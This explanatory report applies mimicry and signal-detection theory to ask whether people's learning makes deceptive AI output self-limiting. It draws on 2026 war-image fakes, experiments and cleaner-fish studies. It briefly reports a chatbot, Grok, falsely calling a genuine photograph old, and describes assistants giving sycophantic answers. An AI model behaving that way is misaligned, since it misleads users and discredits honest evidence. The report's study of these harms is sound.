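# Whether human learning makes deceptive AI outputs self-limiting as they become common

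## The question and the terms it needs

Generative AI systems can produce photographs, voices, videos and written messages that many people take for genuine, and assistants built on them sometimes give confident answers that are wrong. As such output spreads, people gain more experience of it. Something similar happens with harmless insects that birds avoid because they look like wasps. If these imitators multiply until most wasp-coloured insects are harmless, birds that try one usually find good food, and the pattern protects much less well. The question is whether human learning alone will likewise make misleading AI output not worth producing as it becomes common, or whether people will fail to learn, or learn to distrust honest sources as well.

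Suppose a reader follows the war between Iran, Israel and the United States on social media in March 2026. One video seems to show a missile hitting a building in Tel Aviv. *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, found that the clip was AI-generated and had passed a million views on X. Another video, probably also AI-generated, shows Dubai's airport in flames. A still image, shared by a British member of parliament, shows people leaning over the body bags of children after a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. An expert consulted by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said this image was AI-generated too. The reader believes all three, then reads the corrections. Later, the reader sees a genuine photograph of the ruined school.

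Some real users who faced this choice rejected the genuine picture. *AI on the frontlines*, a round-up from the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking network, reports that they accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake, and said the picture came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. They claimed the picture was old rather than AI-made, and we can't tell from such a case whether earlier fakes had caused their distrust, but either way they disbelieved an honest source.

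### Three answers

The hopeful answer starts from the fact that a signal can deceive only where people expect it to mean something, and each deception weakens that expectation. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, infers that rational learning and evolutionary dynamics give us "a sort of immunity to sustained, large-scale deception". On this view, the reader ends the week with better habits, such as checking who posted a picture, looking for a second angle, and waiting an hour before sharing. Genuine photographs pass those checks because real events leave other traces. Journalists in the EBU network, for example, located the Minab school from satellite imagery and confirmed the area with eyewitness videos. Fakes fail the checks, so fewer people share them and their makers eventually stop producing them.

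The pessimistic answer is that the reader learned only that war pictures on social media are unreliable. Someone who could not see what was wrong with the burial image also cannot tell that the photograph is genuine, and so doubts both. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes the danger that people who learn how well deepfakes deceive may trust all online video less, including authentic video. Guilty people can then dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* discusses the worry that the mere possibility of a fake may linger in viewers' minds and weaken the standing of video as a whole, so a reader could lose trust without ever having seen a fake. *Real Fakes*, also a work of philosophy, adds that fakes can undermine warrant, the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge. A reader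 who correctly believes the Minab photograph may therefore no longer know that it is true.

A third possibility is that people may learn very little. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which participants told deepfakes from real videos no better than chance and overestimated their own skill. People who don't notice their mistakes have no reason to change their habits. Fakes would continue to deceive them, and they would continue to believe genuine photographs too, but without good grounds.

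Rosenstock's paper contains support for all three answers, and one of its examples shows why they differ. A vendor sells a bag of rice marked 5 kg that holds 2 kg. The buyer stops trusting that vendor rather than concluding that "5 kg" now means 2 kg. Relying on labels at all becomes unwise only when false ones are numerous and flagrant. Learning therefore protects honest sellers as long as buyers can identify who deceived them. Photo agencies responded in a similar way after AI-manipulated pictures from Iran reached the newsrooms of RTL and Der Spiegel. DW reported that the pictures had passed through several reputable agencies and were traced to an Iranian supplier, SalamPix, which many agencies then blocked. A person scrolling through reposted images can seldom trace them to their source.

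### What counts as deceptive AI output

Deceptive AI output is AI-produced content that leads its receiver to a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. It comes in three kinds: fabricated media, such as the Tel Aviv video; fraud that an AI system wrote or voiced; and confident falsehoods and flattery from assistants. The kinds can combine. Grok, the chatbot built into X, kept answering for hours that the genuine Minab photograph was old, which helped to discredit it.

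Philosophers have traditionally tied deception to an intention to make someone believe a falsehood. Students of animal signals mostly drop that condition and look at how a signal affects its receiver. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) applied this functional view to AI, following the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2023) likewise requires only that a system systematically cause false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

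*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It calls a signal deceptive if (1) the receiver's action benefits the sender, at least potentially, (2) that action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and (3) that belief differs from the sender's own. This covers sycophancy, an assistant's habit of putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy. Ordinary hallucination, in which a system makes up a reference because it lacks the real one, doesn't qualify because the system doesn't consistently gain from it.

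That last exclusion makes no difference to what the receiver learns. A student who copies an invented reference into an essay holds a false belief, and a teacher who catches it gives the same lesson as if the reference had been forged deliberately. The burial image is an even clearer example. The account behind the earliest copy that Full Fact could find said it had shared the picture "symbolically", to convey the scale of the tragedy. Viewers who took it for a news photograph were still wrong, and those who later read the correction had as much to learn from it as if the account had meant to deceive them.

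Incentives affect the supply of deceptive outputs. A fraudster may stop producing them if they no longer bring in money. Nobody makes money from hallucinations, so no one has a direct reason to produce fewer when fewer people believe them, though customers' complaints may give a developer one.

### Mimics, originals and receivers

In biology, a mimic is a signaller that gains by resembling an honest one. The honest signaller is the original (biologists say "model", but here that word means an AI model). The receiver is the animal or person who must decide how to respond. In the same war, for example, genuine pictures from March show members of Iran's football team holding school bags in memory of the dead of Minab. An AI-made picture of a footballer holding up a pink bag later drew thousands of shares, according to Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*.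 Whoever passes off that picture as real is the mimic, the photographers who covered the team are the originals, and the person deciding whether to share it is the receiver.

How good the resemblance is depends on the receiver. *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* makes this point about animals, whose mimicry is shaped by how the receiver perceives the signal, not by how an instrument would measure it. The expert who examined the burial image for Full Fact noticed that several shrouds carried the same portrait and that other faces were smeared, but someone who glances at the image on a phone for two seconds misses these flaws and sees a funeral.

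With AI assistants, the source of a false answer is also the source of the true answers it resembles, and both come in the same fluent tone. Biologists call this automimicry. For example, monarch caterpillars that carry little poison benefit because predators have learned to avoid the more toxic ones. Dropping a dishonest vendor is a blunt remedy in such a case, because the buyer also loses the rice that the same vendor sells honestly.

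This report distinguishes two forms of mimicry. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species resembles a harmful one and predators leave it alone, as with hoverflies that look like wasps. In aggressive mimicry, a harmful species resembles a harmless or helpful one, and the victim comes closer. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* describes predatory female fireflies that answer the flashes of males of other species and try to eat the males that arrive. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* describes a reef fish that gets within biting range by looking like a cleaner fish. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, found that human hunters used aggressive mimicry in 145 cultures, about 44 per cent of those in their ethnographic database. One Chukchi hunter in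 Siberia wore a seal-shaped hat and scratched the ice with a clawed tool until he was close enough to throw a harpoon.

Deceptive AI output is much closer to the firefly's lure than to the hoverfly's disguise, which succeeds when the bird turns away. A fabricated photograph, a scam email or a flattering answer succeeds only when the receiver accepts it. Even a message that imitates a bank's security warning is a lure, since its sender needs the customer to click.

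This changes who benefits from caution. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) suggests that predators short of time may not try to tell wasps from hoverflies and may instead adopt a "safety first" policy of avoiding anything that looks like a wasp. That policy benefits the hoverfly. When the mimic is a lure, the same caution defeats it but also harms the animal it imitates. A male firefly that ignores every answering flash escapes the predators that imitate females, but he never mates, so the real females lose a mate too.

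Deceptions also differ in whether the receiver can learn from them. A bird that avoids a hoverfly finds out nothing about it, whereas an animal that accepts a lure experiences the consequences. A fish can remember a bitten fin, but a firefly that is eaten cannot learn from the encounter. A person who believes an invented historical detail may never experience any consequences.

Most of the classic theory concerns Batesian mimics, so applying it to other kinds of deception takes some care. Its central principle is that a mimic does less well as mimics become more common relative to originals. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, expect this to hold for deceptive mimicry in general, including mimics that advertise a benefit, such as male bluegill sunfish that pass for females and so reach eggs in another male's nest.

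### Telling apart and doubting

A receiver can respond to deception by improving its discrimination or by raising its threshold, and the two look alike to the deceiver. Discrimination is how well the receiver can tell deceptive signals from honest ones. The threshold is how trustworthy a signal must look before the receiver accepts it. Suppose a reader judges 100 genuine photographs and 100 fakes. Raising the threshold takes no skill, but it makes the reader reject more genuine photographs along with more fakes. With better discrimination, the reader could reject more fakes without rejecting more genuine photographs.

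| Reader | Genuine photographs accepted | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 80 |
| After raising the threshold only | 53 | 36 |
| After learning to discriminate | 90 | 36 |

In both later rows, the number of successful fakes falls from 80 to 36. The honest photographer keeps an audience in the last row but loses two-fifths of it in the second. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such judgements, measures discrimination with a quantity written d′. It is about 0.4 in the first two rows and about 1.6 in the last, so the reader in the second row has grown more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from real photographs. An experiment that showed people only fakes would miss this difference, because both later readers would reject 64 out of 100. The best threshold depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

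People can mistake their own suspicion for skill at spotting fakes. In July 2026 the office of US Senator Mitch McConnell released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility, and social media users pointed to the blurred print on his newspaper as a sign of AI generation or tampering. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, showed the picture to two forensic experts, who found no evidence that AI had made it. One explained that resolution, distance, viewing angle and ordinary camera compression blur small text. The users had treated blurred text as proof of a fake and so rejected a real photograph.

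### Four links

Negative frequency dependence means that a strategy succeeds less often per attempt as it becomes more common. Self-limitation is a stronger condition, which requires that a deception's spread lower its returns enough to halt or reverse that spread. Four things have to happen for human learning to make common fakes less common without also harming honest sources.

1. Receivers find out. They need feedback, information that reaches them afterwards about whether a signal was honest. A correction that most viewers of a video never see teaches most of them nothing.
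2. They learn to tell, rather than only to doubt. Doubt alone can also ruin a deceiver's returns, but it does so by spillover, the loss of trust in honest signals that comes from experience or fear of deceptive ones.
3. Deceivers cannot change faster than receivers learn. Rosenstock describes the opposite case, in which the sender has moved on to a new deception by the time the receiver has adjusted to the old one. A Belgian fact-checker recognised a fake attack on Dubai's Burj Khalifa as the work of "a slightly older AI model" by its cartoonish smoke. That clue expires when the software improves.
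4. Lower returns reduce the supply. A sender who is after money has reason to continue while *p* × *v* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance that a message succeeds, *v* what a success brings in and *c* the cost of one more message. If AI makes *c* very small, *p* can fall a long way before anyone gives up.

The result fails if any one of these is missing, but the harm depends on which one. Deception persists without feedback. If discrimination is missing, deception may well decline, but honest sources lose trust too.

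### Three quantities

People who claim that the public is "getting wise" to AI, or that AI is "destroying trust", often confuse different measures. Negative frequency dependence concerns the success rate, which is the share of deceptive messages that work. The total number of people deceived also depends on how many messages are sent. If 1,000 scam messages succeed one time in ten, they catch 100 people. If 20,000 messages succeed one time in a hundred, they catch 200, so twice as many people lose money even though each message is a tenth as likely to work.

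Trust in honest messages can change independently of both. On 12 May 2026, an X user posted a picture of a genuine Monet painting of water lilies, said that AI had generated it, and asked for a detailed account of what made it inferior to a real Monet. The post drew about seven million views, according to Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (2026). Lichtenberg's (2026) headline describes the response: *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*. Commenters judged an original inferior because they believed it was a mimic, but the episode adds nothing to a count of deceptive AI messages or their victims, because AI had not generated the picture.

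## What mimicry theory predicts when deception becomes common

A bird looking at a striped insect and a person reading a message that claims to come from their bank face the same problem. Some of what they meet is worth accepting, some will hurt them, and the two look alike. *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (Smyth, Pearce and Oaten, 1975) applied signal detection theory to the bird's problem, and biologists have since used the theory to work out how cautious a receiver should be and how that caution should change as mimics spread. The same calculation for the person with the message shows how much less often deception succeeds as it spreads, and how many honest messages the person wrongly rejects as a result.

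### The best threshold

Suppose everything the receiver notices about a message, such as its wording, sender and timing, adds up to one score, *x*, for how trustworthy it looks. Deceptive messages score 0 on average and honest ones score *d*. The scores of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so a middling score can come from either kind. The distance between the averages, *d*, is the discrimination measure d′, which describes how well the receiver can tell the two kinds apart. At *d* = 1 the curves overlap heavily, and at *d* = 3 they overlap only in their tails.

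Let *q* be the share of messages that are deceptive, *B* the gain from accepting an honest one and *C* the loss from accepting a deceptive one. Rejecting a message brings neither gain nor loss. If *h*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) are the heights of the honest and the deceptive curve at score *x*, accepting pays on average when

(1 − *q*) · *h*(*x*) · *B* > *q* · *f*(*x*) · *C*

or, rearranged, when

*h*(*x*) / *f*(*x*) > (*q* / (1 − *q*)) · (*C* / *B*).

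The left side measures how many times likelier the score is to come from an honest message than from a deceptive one, before allowing for how common each kind is. For these two bell curves it equals e^(*dx* − *d*²/2), which rises steadily with *x*. The best policy is therefore a single threshold. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives its position:

*x\** = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) · ln[(*q* / (1 − *q*)) · (*C* / *B*)]

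The receiver should accept every message that scores above *x\** and reject the rest. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* (Sherratt and O'Neill, 2023) gives an equivalent formula. The first term of *x\**, *d*/2, is the midpoint between the two averages. The second moves the threshold up when deceptive messages are common or harmful, and down when they are rare or do little harm. This second term is divided by *d*, so the threshold moves furthest for receivers who are bad at telling the two kinds apart. They get little information from the message, so they have to rely on the odds that it is deceptive.

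A bird accepts a striped insect by attacking it, which benefits the bird if the insect is a hoverfly and harms it if the insect is a wasp. When hoverflies multiply, the harmful share *q* falls, the threshold drops, and birds attack more striped insects of both kinds. With a lure, the mimic is harmful, so more mimics raise *q* and the threshold, and receivers reject more messages of both kinds. In both cases, each mimic and each original does worse as mimics spread, even though the threshold moves in opposite directions.

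### A worked example

Suppose that falling for a deceptive message costs four times what an honest one brings in, so *C*/*B* = 4. The formula then gives these results for a poor discriminator (*d* = 1) and a good one (*d* = 3):

| Discrimination | Deceptive share | Deceptive messages accepted | Honest messages accepted | Successful deceptions per 100 messages | Honest messages rejected per 100 messages |
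|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 5% | 86% | 98% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| *d* = 1 | 20% | 31% | 69% | 6.2 | 24.7 |
| *d* = 1 | 50% | 3% | 19% | 1.5 | 40.6 |
| *d* = 3 | 5% | 16% | 98% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| *d* = 3 | 20% | 7% | 93% | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| *d* = 3 | 50% | 2.5% | 85% | 1.2 | 7.5 |

When deceptive messages are rare, a receiver who discriminates poorly does best to accept almost everything. Once they make up half of all messages, the receiver's best threshold for acceptance is much stricter, and each deceptive message is about 29 times less likely to succeed. This is strong negative frequency dependence, and it occurs without the receiver getting any better at spotting deception. The stricter threshold also cuts the acceptance of honest messages from 98 to 19 per cent, so the same change in behaviour causes both self-limitation and spillover.

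When half of all messages are deceptive, the good discriminator accepts 2.5 per cent of the deceptive ones, about the same as the poor discriminator. But it still accepts 85 per cent of the honest ones, more than four times the poor discriminator's rate.

The number of successful deceptions can rise before it falls. At *d* = 1, it peaks at about 6.6 per 100 messages, when roughly one message in seven is deceptive. *Learning to avoid aposematic prey* (Lynn, 2005) used this pattern to explain why birds in three experiments attacked more warning-coloured prey when those prey were more common. Older theories of learning implied that a bird needs a fixed number of bad meals to learn to avoid such prey, or fewer when the prey are common. Lynn pointed out that a bird should attack readily while bad prey are rare. As bad prey become more common, the bird at first makes more mistakes because it has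 more chances to make them, and mistakes decline only when its increased caution outweighs those extra chances. The number of people deceived by AI output can therefore rise even when people are learning as they should.

How long the number of successful deceptions keeps rising also depends on whether deceptive messages replace honest ones or are added to them. Suppose deceptive messages are added to a constant 100 honest ones. For the poor discriminator, successful deceptions peak at about 8, when there are about 20 deceptive messages, and fall to 3 by the time there are 100. For the good discriminator, they rise slowly until deceptive messages outnumber honest ones by about nine to one, but never get much above 3. The good discriminator falls for fewer deceptive messages until they slightly outnumber honest ones. After that, the poor discriminator falls for fewer, but only by rejecting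 almost everything. With 200 deceptive messages, about 1 succeeds against the poor discriminator, who accepts 6 of the 100 honest messages, and about 3 succeed against the good one, who accepts 79.

### Where the spread stops

Deception stops yielding a net gain once its success rate falls to *c*/*v*, the cost of a message divided by the gain from a success. Suppose that ratio is 31 per cent and receivers are poor at telling deceptive messages from honest ones. Deception then spreads until it makes up 20 per cent of messages. If AI cuts the cost of a message tenfold, the ratio falls to about 3 per cent and deception spreads until it makes up half. Deception limits itself in both cases, and fewer deceptions succeed at the lower cost, 1.5 per 100 messages instead of 6.2. But honest senders then bear most of the damage, because receivers reject four-fifths of their messages.

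Receivers' skill at discrimination changes this less than one might hope. Against good discriminators, expensive messages stop at about 1 per cent of the total, but cheap ones still reach about 44 per cent. Honest senders, however, keep 87 per cent of their acceptances.

Receivers gain more from skill at detecting deception once deception is widespread. If each accepted honest message gains a receiver 1 point and each successful deception loses 4, the good discriminator earns 14 points more per 100 messages than the poor one when 5 per cent of messages are deceptive. The advantage is 39 points at 20 per cent and 34 at 50 per cent. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* makes the same point about evolution: when mimics make a signal unreliable enough, selection favours receivers that are better at telling mimics from honest signallers. This is the best theoretical reason for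 hope, but receivers may not be able to become more skilful even when they would benefit.

Deceivers also have more reason to improve when receivers are wary. Suppose a deceiver improves its messages enough to raise their average score by 0.1 while the threshold stays the same. This brings 2.5 per cent more successes against the trusting receiver in the first row of the table and 25 per cent more against the wary one in the third row. In theory, the opposite holds for harmless mimics. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, review eleven explanations for why so many of these mimics are crude copies and find the most support for "relaxed selection": when the original is dangerous or abundant, predators are so cautious that a rough likeness protects nearly as well as a perfect one. A receiver's caution instead makes crude lures fail, so those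 that still succeed are increasingly the ones that look most like honest messages.

### People in the predator's place

In a 2006 experiment, biologists tested the theory on human volunteers, who hunted computer-generated prey for points. Mimics were profitable to attack, unlike the originals, and both varied in appearance along a single dimension. The experimenters changed how closely the mimics resembled the originals on average and what share of the prey they made up. The volunteers' choices came close to the theory's predictions, including a threshold in appearance beyond which they seldom attacked. When the experimenters let the prey evolve according to which ones survived, the prey's appearance also changed much as the theory predicted.

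Sherratt and O'Neill list this experiment among the tests that let players see examples before the scoring begins. Such tests show that people can use a sensible threshold once they know what they are facing, but not that they can find one unaided. To study that, Sherratt and O'Neill showed 36 volunteers 50 grey circles each, one at a time, with no examples beforehand. Players gained a point for accepting a good circle and lost a point for accepting a bad one, and the shade of grey was the only clue to which were good. The average shades of good and bad circles were either 1 or 3 standard deviations apart, the same two levels of discrimination as in the table, and either 70 or 30 per cent of the circles were good. Players found out immediately whether a circle was good, but only if they accepted it.

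The volunteers earned more than they would have by accepting at random, but less than a player who knew the best threshold from the start. Overall, their choices best fit a rule in which the chance of accepting a circle rose gradually with its expected payoff, based on what the player had seen so far. But when Sherratt and O'Neill analysed the four versions of the game separately, a cruder rule fit best in three of them. That rule sets the threshold halfway between the average good circle and the average bad circle accepted so far, regardless of how common bad circles are.

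A receiver who stays at the midpoint doesn't become more cautious as deception spreads, so deception's success rate never falls as self-limitation would require. One of the three versions was the game in which 70 per cent of the circles were bad and the shades were hard to tell apart. Ignoring the odds is especially harmful there, because the best threshold lets through about 9 per cent of bad circles and the midpoint about 31 per cent. With eight or ten players in each version, this is only a hint about how people decide. It suggests that the shift the whole prediction depends on may be slow or incomplete, even when people get accurate feedback after every acceptance.

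The other quantity in the formula that an experimenter can vary is the penalty for a mistake. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, had 30 people at the University of Lincoln each judge 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels. Each pixel in the originals had an equal chance of being blue or yellow. The mimics ranged from almost the same mixture to mostly blue or mostly yellow. Players earned a point for attacking a mimic and lost a point for attacking an original, which also set off a wristband. The wristband gave half of the players a vibration and the other half an electric shock about as strong as the static from a car door.

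Players who risked a shock needed less resemblance to an original before they avoided a pattern, and they took longer to attack the doubtful ones. Pike and Burman were interested in what this means for mimics, which can be cruder when the original is more dangerous. For someone who receives messages, the mimic in this game corresponds to an honest message in an inbox full of scams, because it was safe and worth having but resembled something harmful. On that reading, the experiment measured spillover, since a harsher penalty for error made people turn down more of the good patterns. It did not make them detectably better at avoiding the bad ones, but the two groups together already avoided 93 per cent of the originals, which left little room for improvement.

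Evidence from other species mostly supports the same conclusion. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited an influential 1989 version of the threshold theory. Of the 45 that took a hypothesis directly from it, about four-fifths found what it predicted. Most of the research concerned insects, often ones deciding whether to let a stranger into the nest. In some of the failures, the threshold moved but the errors did not change as expected. For example, when experimenters moved stores of resin between hives of a stingless bee, the bees sometimes made more mistakes of one kind without making fewer of the other. This is the worst case for an honest sender, because receivers have become more suspicious without becoming any safer.

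### When refusing has a price

The formula treats each message as the only one the receiver will ever get. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, showed that its main prediction can reverse when the receiver makes a series of decisions. They imagined an animal that uses one unit of food reserves in every period and finds two if it forages. It dies if it runs out of reserves or forages while a predator is near, and it can breed once it has saved ten units. Each time it hears a rustle in the grass, it must decide whether to run. The standard formula predicts that the animal should run more readily when predators are common, but they calculated that it should run less readily.

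The reason is that hiding only postpones the risk. When predators are rare, the animal can skip a meal because a safe one will soon come along, but when they are always about, the next meal will be just as dangerous and the animal will be hungrier. Trimmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to food that may be poisonous. A forager should refuse anything slightly suspect if poison is rare, but may have to eat things it is unsure of if poison is everywhere. McNamara and Trimmer (2018), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, found that the reversal often holds even for an animal that uses the same threshold however hungry it is.

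The standard prediction still holds if the animal loses nothing by hiding, or if the danger is likely to pass soon, because waiting then makes sense. When the animal may die of something unrelated, such as disease, caution first increases as predators become more common and decreases only when they are very common.

These conditions translate fairly easily to people. Someone who ignores a doubtful message about a prize gives up nothing they were counting on, so prize scams should do worse as they spread, as the theory ordinarily predicts. But if half of job advertisements are fake, a person who needs work is in the hungry animal's position. Their savings shrink each week and next week's advertisements will be no better, so they may answer one they would have skipped in better times. Deception aimed at needs that people can't put off may therefore not be self-limiting, even if everyone knows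 how common it is.

Holen and Sherratt (2020) replied by bringing together signal detection studies of prey choice, mate search, helping relatives and aggressive mimicry that already allowed for repeated encounters. They showed that these studies share a framework in which a greater chance of something undesirable can either lower or raise acceptance. In the cases they reviewed, it raised acceptance only when the undesirable thing was bad relative to the alternatives the receiver could expect to find, rather than bad in itself.

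A scam that empties a bank account is worse than no offer at all, but a flattering answer from an assistant is often better than no answer if it contains some useful advice, though worse than a frank one. If frank answers become rare, waiting for one is less likely to succeed, so a sensible user accepts flattery more often. The theory therefore gives most reason to expect self-limitation in fraud that does serious harm, and much less reason to expect it in mildly misleading output that people tolerate because it is still somewhat useful.

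### When numbers and skill also change

The basic theory also assumes that the number of receivers and their ability to tell mimics from originals stay constant. Dill (1975), in *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry*, simulated a predator that takes fewer risks with striped prey when other food is plentiful, which should protect the mimics. Kikuchi, Barfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Predator Population Dynamics on Batesian Mimicry Complexes*, also let the predator population grow, which could reverse the prediction. More alternative food supported more predators, and this harmed the mimics even though each predator had good reason to avoid them. The originals were sometimes harmed too, but less than the mimics.

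A predator that uses a lure deceives its prey, so it benefits when more prey are nearby. The comparison with online platforms is loose, but good, honest material that draws people to a platform could increase the number deceived there, even if each visitor is as careful as before. If disappointed visitors leave, deceivers lose targets and honest contributors lose readers. Researchers would miss that loss if they measured only how carefully the remaining visitors judge what they see.

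Skill can improve with exposure. Lynn notes that an inexperienced animal may see that two prey look different and still not know which one to avoid. Practice can reduce this uncertainty. In the table, when a receiver moves from *d* = 1 to *d* = 3 while deception grows from 5 to 50 per cent of messages, its acceptance of deceptive messages falls from 86 to 2.5 per cent, and its acceptance of honest messages falls by only 13 percentage points. This hopeful result depends on honest and deceptive messages differing in ways receivers can learn to detect, and deceivers can remove those differences.

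Abundance may affect perception in less helpful ways. In *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems* (2026), Sun and Ke modeled a predator whose perception of the similarity between mimic and original depends on how common each prey type is. In their simulations, such predators attacked crude mimics less, which helped keep the system stable. Mimics were also most numerous when their resemblance was moderate rather than perfect. Mimic and original then persist together, so the system can be stable without deception disappearing.

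Receivers can also check a signal before accepting or rejecting it. Some birds pick up a doubtful insect, taste it and spit it out. According to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, they did this most when mimics made up 40 or 60 per cent of the prey, and least when mimics were very rare or very common. Similarly, a person can phone the bank before clicking on a message that claims to come from it. The call takes a few minutes and is most worthwhile when the message could easily be either genuine or fake.

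### Knowing the odds

The figures in the table are for a receiver who knows *q*, *B*, *C* and both bell curves. Predators may have inherited roughly the right caution from ancestors that lived with the same mimics. People facing a new kind of AI output have no such inheritance, so they must estimate the deceptive share from what they happen to see and hear.

Suppose the poor discriminator believes that 5 per cent of messages are deceptive when the true figure has risen to 20 per cent. By the formula, about 17 deceptions per 100 messages then succeed, compared with 6 if the estimate were right. A rapid rise in deception therefore favours the deceiver until people correct their estimates.

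Someone who has read alarming reports might believe that half of all messages are deceptive when only 5 per cent are. Of every 100 messages, they would reject 77 honest ones to avoid about four deceptions. If each honest message accepted gains one point and each deception accepted loses four, they would miss out on about 59 of the 76 points they could have earned. Honest senders would lose four-fifths of their audience while deception is still rare.

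Experience should correct too much trust better than too much strictness. Scharf and colleagues suggest that receivers may revise their thresholds continually, so that a chance run of bad encounters makes them increasingly strict. The grey-circle game shows why they may struggle to relax again. Overly trusting players accepted many circles and soon discovered how many were bad. Players who had become too strict rejected most circles and, since a rejected circle revealed nothing, had little chance of finding out how many of those were good.

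## What happens to animals that often meet mimics

A reef fish that becomes too strict about who may clean it keeps its parasites, which is a more serious loss than the points people lost by being too strict in the grey-circle game. On reefs in the Indian and Pacific Oceans, fish visit the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small striped fish that eats parasites off them, and many hold still in a pose to ask for cleaning. The bluestriped fangblenny looks like a young cleaner wrasse, but it bites off scales and pieces of fin. It is an aggressive mimic, like a scam email, and biologists have measured how well it does when it is common and how much it harms the real cleaners.

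### Cleaners, biters and their customers

*Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis* (Cheney and Côté, 2005) found that fangblennies attacked more successfully where they were rarer relative to cleaner wrasse, an example of negative frequency dependence in the wild. Their attacks also succeeded more often where potential victims were dense, perhaps because each victim then met a mimic less often. For example, a fangblenny that attacks 60 times a day among 20 potential victims would attack each one three times a day, giving it plenty of chances to learn. Among 600, it would attack each one only once every ten days, even if the ratio of mimics to wrasse were the same.

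The second finding matters for any deception that can easily reach new victims, because such deception can become much more common overall without any one person gaining much more experience of it. A fraudster who sends a million messages to ten thousand people gives each of them a hundred chances to learn, but sending the same number to a million people gives each person only one.

Mimicry also harms the honest cleaners. *Distance-dependent costs and benefits of aggressive mimicry in a cleaning symbiosis* (Côté and Cheney, 2004) tested whether the fangblenny gains from resembling the wrasse, and the wrasse loses, only when the two live near each other. Both the gain and the loss depended on the distance between them.

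That left open why customers stay away. They might leave as soon as they notice a fangblenny, or they might be responding to its bites. Cheney (2011) compared these explanations on the Great Barrier Reef in *Cleaner wrasse mimics inflict higher costs on their models*. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Mimics make cleaning business harder*, Cheney watched a fangblenny for 20 minutes, then the young wrasse it lived beside for 20 minutes, then a wrasse without a mimic on a similar stretch of reef nearby, and repeated this 25 times with different fish.

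Cheney found that cleaner wrasse with a mimic fangblenny beside them did less cleaning than those without one, and did least where the mimic attacked most. The study was observational, so other differences between sites could have contributed. But the pattern can't be explained by busy sites giving fangblennies more fish to bite, because then the most aggressive mimics would have lived beside the busiest wrasse. Client fish seem to respond to actual attacks, using a wrasse less the more its neighbouring mimic bites.

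Fish also avoided the places where mimics attacked often, so cleaner wrasse there lost more clients than wrasse elsewhere on the reef. The fish resemble the buyer who gives up on one rice vendor but not on labels in general. They can limit their distrust because cleaners and mimics both stay near a fixed spot, whereas someone who sees a fabricated picture reposted by a friend has no such spot to avoid.

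Johnson and Hull (2006) question whether the fangblenny's disguise deceives its victims. In *Interactions between fangblennies (Plagiotremus rhinorhynchus) and their potential victims*, they report watching 14 fangblennies on a small area of reef near Hoga Island in Indonesia. If the disguise worked as a lure, the fish that posed for cleaning should have been the easiest to bite. But the fangblennies ignored 63.6 per cent of posing fish, and only 7.4 per cent of attacks on posing fish succeeded, compared with 71.6 per cent of surprise attacks. Johnson and Hull concluded that mimicry plays only a minor part in attracting victims. They suggested that the likeness instead lets fangblennies hunt where adult wrasse are common, so it may deceive the wrasse rather than the fish that come to be cleaned.

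If they are right, the fangblenny is a weaker parallel for a scam email, which fails unless the receiver cooperates. The fangblenny may succeed less where it is common because fish learn to watch for biters rather than to doubt cleaners. The harm to the wrasse does not depend on this dispute, because customers bitten at a cleaning site have reason to avoid it whether or not they mistook the biter for a cleaner.

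Johnson and Hull's results don't support the idea that need makes victims careless, because the fish posing to be cleaned were the hardest to bite. But posing shows that a fish wants cleaning, not how badly it needs it. A fish covered in parasites might still be like the hungry animal in Trimmer and colleagues' calculations, which had to take risks because it couldn't postpone eating. The posing fish may also have been harder to bite because they were smaller than average, or because a fish that holds still for a cleaner watches closely whatever approaches.

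The false cleanerfish, another species that imitates the wrasse, provides better evidence of both deception and learning. According to *Who Resembles Whom?*, fish pose to it as they do to a real cleaner, and even young cleaner wrasse occasionally do so. A fish sometimes poses to the same imitator and is attacked several times in rapid succession before it starts to avoid it. With experience, fish learn to tell the two species apart rather than merely becoming more suspicious, and they then avoid or attack the imitator. But this learning can take more than one bite, even though the feedback is immediate and painful.

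### Tasting before swallowing

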